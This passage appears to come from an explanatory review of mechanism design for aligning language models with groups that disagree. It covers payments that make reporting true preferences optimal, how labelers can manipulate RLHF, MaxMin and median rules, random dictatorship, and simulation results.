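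An additional simulation has three groups with 3, 2 and 1 members, who value helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. It uses scores from another team's paper, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Group 1 misstates its size:

| Claimed size ÷ true size | Valuation | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 1 (honest) | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
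| 2 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

If group 1 reports honestly, it pays nearly four-fifths of its valuation. It loses only 0.07 by overstating its size by half, and overstating further changes nothing because the provider has already picked the candidate that group 1 likes best. With sizes of 4, 5 and 3, overstating by half doesn't change the provider's choice, so the group ends up with 0.43, the same as if it had been honest. Claiming triple its size leaves it with –2.51.

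The short list of candidates also limits how good the compromise can be. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that averaging weights performs about as well as full training on several rewards. But in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), plain interpolation of weights scored 0.743 on hypervolume, a standard measure of the range and quality of a method's trade-offs, against 0.874 for components trained together and 0.685 for the untrained base model. Honesty would still be optimal with a poor list, but the provider might miss a model that all the groups prefer.

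A synthetic test without a language model covered many more preference profiles. It had five groups of 1 to 10 members each, ten possible responses and randomly drawn rewards. Group 1 used the lie from the proof of Theorem 4.2, shifting some of its score from its least-liked response to its favourite, while the other groups reported honestly. Averaged over 100,000 samples, a shift of 0.1 increased group 1's valuation by 0.018 but reduced its utility by 0.0056.

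Small lies barely reduced a group's utility. A shift of 0.001 lowered it by about 0.00001, and doubling the shift roughly quadrupled the loss, as one would expect near a maximum, where utility is almost flat. The payment therefore discourages large exaggerations much more strongly than slight ones, and a group that makes a small error in estimating its own preferences loses very little utility.

No test of this payment on newer models or with human participants seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) used similar pairs of rewards, including humour and harmlessness, with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, but to compare training methods. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studied strategic reports by simulating them while fine-tuning GPT-2 to judge whether a radio channel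 was busy. Its method uses no money. It gives more weight to workers whose past reports proved accurate, which is possible because the platform can later find out whether the channel was busy. A provider has no such check on whether a hospital prefers cautious answers. How staff would respond to the charges, and whether they would understand that honesty served them best, remain untested.

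## What the result means for aligning AI with people who disagree

People have an incentive to exaggerate their preferences whenever a developer adds up what they report and trains a model on the total. This holds even if they aren't customers of a fine-tuning service, like the groups Sun and colleagues describe. Ordinary RLHF does something similar when it pools comparisons from many labelers. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF without a penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score, which gives a response one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Voters can manipulate this score by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last. Two surveys, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), accordingly treat learning from people who disagree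 as a mechanism-design problem.

A single labeler who lies about their preferences can make the outcome much worse for the others. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this example. Nine labelers care only about accuracy, and a tenth cares only about humour. One response is accurate, and the other is very long and slightly funny. Nobody cares about length, but the tenth labeler claims to care about it intensely, so the long response wins. The tenth labeler gains a little humour, while the other nine get nothing they value. The lie works because the nine have weak preferences, which together count for no more than the strongest preference one labeler may report.

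In a large population, one person usually gains little by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose the two-response example had a thousand people of each type instead of one, with λ raised a thousandfold to keep the trained model the same. Someone with rewards (1, 0.5) who reported (1, 0) would gain about 0.00006, compared with 0.062 in the original example. But if all thousand people of that type exaggerated in the same way, each would gain 0.062. Exaggeration in a public consultation is therefore mainly a danger when people organize to do it.

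### Influence follows willingness to pay

The payment assumes that a unit of reward is worth one unit of money to every group. Suppose instead that the members of group $i$ value it at $c$ units. The group's utility is then

$$u_i = \Bigl[\,c\,w_i\, v_i(\theta'; \text{rm}_i) + O_{-i}(\theta')\Bigr] - \max_\theta O_{-i}(\theta).$$

The group still can't change the last term, but the bracket is now the provider's objective for a group of size $c\,w_i$. The group therefore does best to report its true scores and $c$ times its true size. With $c = 2$, a group of 3 members reports 6, as long as the publicly known cap on group sizes is at least 6.

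Checking membership lists would not fully prevent this, because a group can often get the same effect by misstating its scores. In the two-response example, a one-member group 1 with $c = 2$ can report (1, 0) instead of claiming a second member. With $c = 0.5$, the group does best by understating its preference and reporting (1, 0.75).

If group 1 has $c = 2$ and acts on it, the probability of A rises from 0.426 to 0.550. Group 2's utility falls from 0.580 to 0.485, although its preferences and size have not changed. Group 1 pays more for the change, but the provider keeps the money, so group 2 gets no compensation.

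When the groups are firms, the provider may want them to adjust their reported sizes to their stakes. The RLHF Game puts every group's scores on the same scale, so a hospital that would lose a million dollars from bad answers can look the same as one that would lose a thousand. If each firm makes this adjustment, the provider trains the model that maximizes the total dollar value to its clients minus the penalty.

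Other payment designs also tie influence to money. According to Sun and colleagues, Duetting and colleagues combine preferences so that a participant's influence rises with their bid, but do not address participants lying about their preferences. The MOSAIC auction of Soumalias and colleagues does address such lies.

For a public, $c$ is harder to interpret. It may be high because people care a lot about the model's answers, or because they have money to spare. The provider can't tell which from the reports, so a wealthy group with mild preferences can have as much influence as a poor group with strong ones. A provider that knew how much of $c$ came from wealth could correct for it by charging richer groups more. For example, if the 3-member group had $c = 2$ only because it was rich, doubling its charge would make 3 its best report again. But the provider would need reliable information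 about each group's wealth, which groups would have a reason to understate.

### Aims that do not add up

A developer may want to protect minorities rather than maximize the groups' total valuation. One way is to maximize Nash social welfare, the product of the groups' valuations, which falls to zero if any group gets nothing. Another is MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. The affine maximizer payment works for neither, because it requires the objective to be a sum that includes the group's own utility as a term. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes a minimum, which is not a sum. Taking logarithms turns the Nash product into a sum, but each term is the logarithm of a group's valuation, which is not what the group itself maximizes.

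Rules that help the worst-off also need protection from lies, because labelers can gain by appearing badly off. In an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeler gets 0.5 from response X and 0.75 from response Y, while another gets 0.5 from X and 0.375 from Y. MaxMin-RLHF picks X because the worse-off labeler gets 0.5 under X and only 0.375 under Y. If the labeler who prefers Y claims to get nothing from X, the rule picks Y.

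Some other payment might still work, but an example shows what could rule it out. The rule in this example maximizes the lowest valuation per member, without the penalty, and group 2 reports (0.2, 1) as before. If group 1 is one person with rewards (1, 0), the rule gives A a probability of 0.556. If group 1 is three people with rewards (1, 0.5), the probability is only 0.385, because they are fairly content with B.

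The three people would together gain 0.256 by posing as the single person, so to deter them, the charge for the single person's report must be at least 0.256 higher than the charge for theirs. But the single person would then pose as the three, losing only 0.171 to save at least 0.256, so no payment can deter both lies. The rule gives the larger group less of A, even though that group has more to gain from it. If the provider could verify group sizes, a suitable payment would exist in this two-response case.

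The general test is cycle monotonicity. It holds the other groups' reports fixed and arranges any number of group $i$'s possible types in a circle, where a type is a reward model together with a size. It then measures how much each type's valuation rises if it reports honestly instead of posing as the type before it. A training rule satisfies cycle monotonicity if the sum of these amounts is at least zero for every circle. In the example, the sum is 0.171 – 0.256 = –0.085, so the rule there fails.

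If some payment makes a training rule strategyproof, the rule must satisfy cycle monotonicity. Each type's gain from reporting honestly, rather than as the next type in a cycle, must be at least the difference in price between the two reports. These price differences cancel around the full cycle, so the gains must sum to at least zero. Rochet proved the converse: if a rule meets this condition, some payment makes it strategyproof. The condition is hard to check because there are infinitely many cycles, and Sun and colleagues leave the search for a simpler one to future work. They credit Park and colleagues with analyzing which of various training rules payments can make strategyproof.

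### The price of doing without money

Kleine Buening and colleagues call financial incentives "often impractical" and look for strategyproof methods that don't use them. They prove that any such method may, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of labelers and welfare is the sum of their rewards.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a response, and each voter becomes a labeler who gives a reward of 1 to their first choice, slightly less than 1 to their second, and almost nothing to the rest. A strategyproof RLHF method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either always follows one voter or only ever picks between the same two candidates.

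Both kinds of rule can fail badly. If the method always follows one of the ten labelers, the other nine may all most want that labeler's second choice. The method then achieves a welfare of 1 when almost 10 was possible. If it only picks between two responses, all ten labelers may want a third.

Randomness doesn't help, because a later theorem by Gibbard shows that any strategyproof rule using chance must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. Suppose each labeler has a different first choice but all share the same second choice. Following a randomly chosen labeler gives a welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost 10. A provider that charged for influence could train for the shared second choice, because the payments let it trust labelers' reports of how much they like that choice.

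### Taking the median preference

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem by assuming that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length or caution. They also assume that the model can set the average level of each feature independently. The second assumption rules out the election in the proof, because choosing one candidate there means rejecting the others.

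The Pessimistic Median of MLEs method uses each labeler's comparisons to estimate how much weight they give each feature. It then takes the median weight for each feature and trains the model to optimize for these medians. ("Pessimistic" means that it allows for estimation error by preparing for the worst plausible values.) If the median labeler dislikes caution, someone who likes it cannot change the median by exaggerating, and claiming to dislike it could only move the median further from what they want.

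This makes honesty optimal when the estimates are exact. Estimation errors in real data can turn a slightly positive median negative, which leaves some room for manipulation. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. This maximum also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the model might do, including behaviour that would occur only if a labeler lied.

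The median ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose two labelers give caution a weight of –0.1 and a third gives it +1. The total is +0.8, so a cautious model would serve the three best overall, but the median is –0.1, so the method trains an incautious one. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their method approaches the best possible welfare as labelers and comparisons increase, because the median approaches the average. This holds if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. Also, if the number of labelers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the bound on estimation losses from growing.

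### Voting on each answer

Another way to avoid payments is to ignore strength of preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers questions with two possible answers, where people vote for the one they prefer. Voting question by question is strategyproof if an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it, because no one can gain by voting for the answer they like less.

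Random dictatorship is a rule of this kind. For each question, it picks a participant at random and gives the answer that person prefers. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer, the model gives one 60% of the time. Under the paper's assumption that preferences are weighted sums of known features, the developer can replace the lottery with a single model that gives each participant the same average benefit as the lottery would, or as close to it as the developer likes.

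Random dictatorship also explains why RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule when labelers can lie only about which answer they prefer. When the training questions match those the model later faces, pooled RLHF has the same effect, on average, as answering each question the way a randomly chosen labeler would. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, this amounts to voting on each question separately. The result assumes that the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other, with the probabilities it learned from the comparisons. But the RLHF that Kim and colleagues compare to a Borda count always gives the highest-scoring answer.

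This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that groups usually gain by exaggerating, because the groups they studied report numerical scores and can widen the gap between them, which is impossible in a vote. In the two-response example, random dictatorship chooses A half the time whether group 1's rewards are (1, 0.5) or (1, 0). The groups have utilities of 0.750 and 0.600, higher than the 0.683 and 0.580 they get under the payment. But the provider's objective falls from 1.361 to 1.350, because the model no longer reflects group 2's stronger preference.

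The loss can be far larger. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that would seriously harm the hundredth, random dictatorship gives that answer 99% of the time. The paper proves that, in the worst case, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible welfare gain.

Disagreements among real people may be milder. The paper applied its methods to human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what was better and differed in how much it mattered to them. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, some of whom would have been better off with a model that answered at random. The paper also describes a method that prevents this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare. But the method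 otherwise maximizes a weighted sum of reported preferences, so people can again benefit from exaggerating.

### Rewarding accuracy, or limiting what lies can achieve

Labelers may want influence for its own sake. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, rely on this in the original version of their accuracy-based weighting. Each labeler states the probability that one response is better than another. Once customers reveal which response they prefer, the labeler loses weight in proportion to the squared error of the forecast. A labeler who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

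Over $T$ rounds, the system's total shortfall relative to always following the best labeler grows only with the square root of $T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. The median fails in this setting because labelers who want to be the median will report whatever they expect others to report. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labelers care about how the model behaves, not about the weight the system gives them.

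Kim and colleagues limit what lying can achieve rather than trying to remove the incentive to lie. They want the model to give each response about as often as people rank it first. Random dictatorship would do this exactly, but with more than two responses, pooled comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each one first. Their method therefore uses an upper limit on that number, which is the smallest share of people who prefer the response in any of its pairwise comparisons. If that share is 30%, at most 30% of people can rank the response first. The model gives each response a probability proportional to its limit.

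Under this rule, a group that makes up a share $w$ of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1 + w)/2$ by lying. This guarantee is loose, since it would let a fifth of the population get its favourite 60% of the time. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, lying had a much smaller effect. It raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 0.061 under standard RLHF, and by 0.0009 under a version of the method that leans somewhat more towards widely preferred films.
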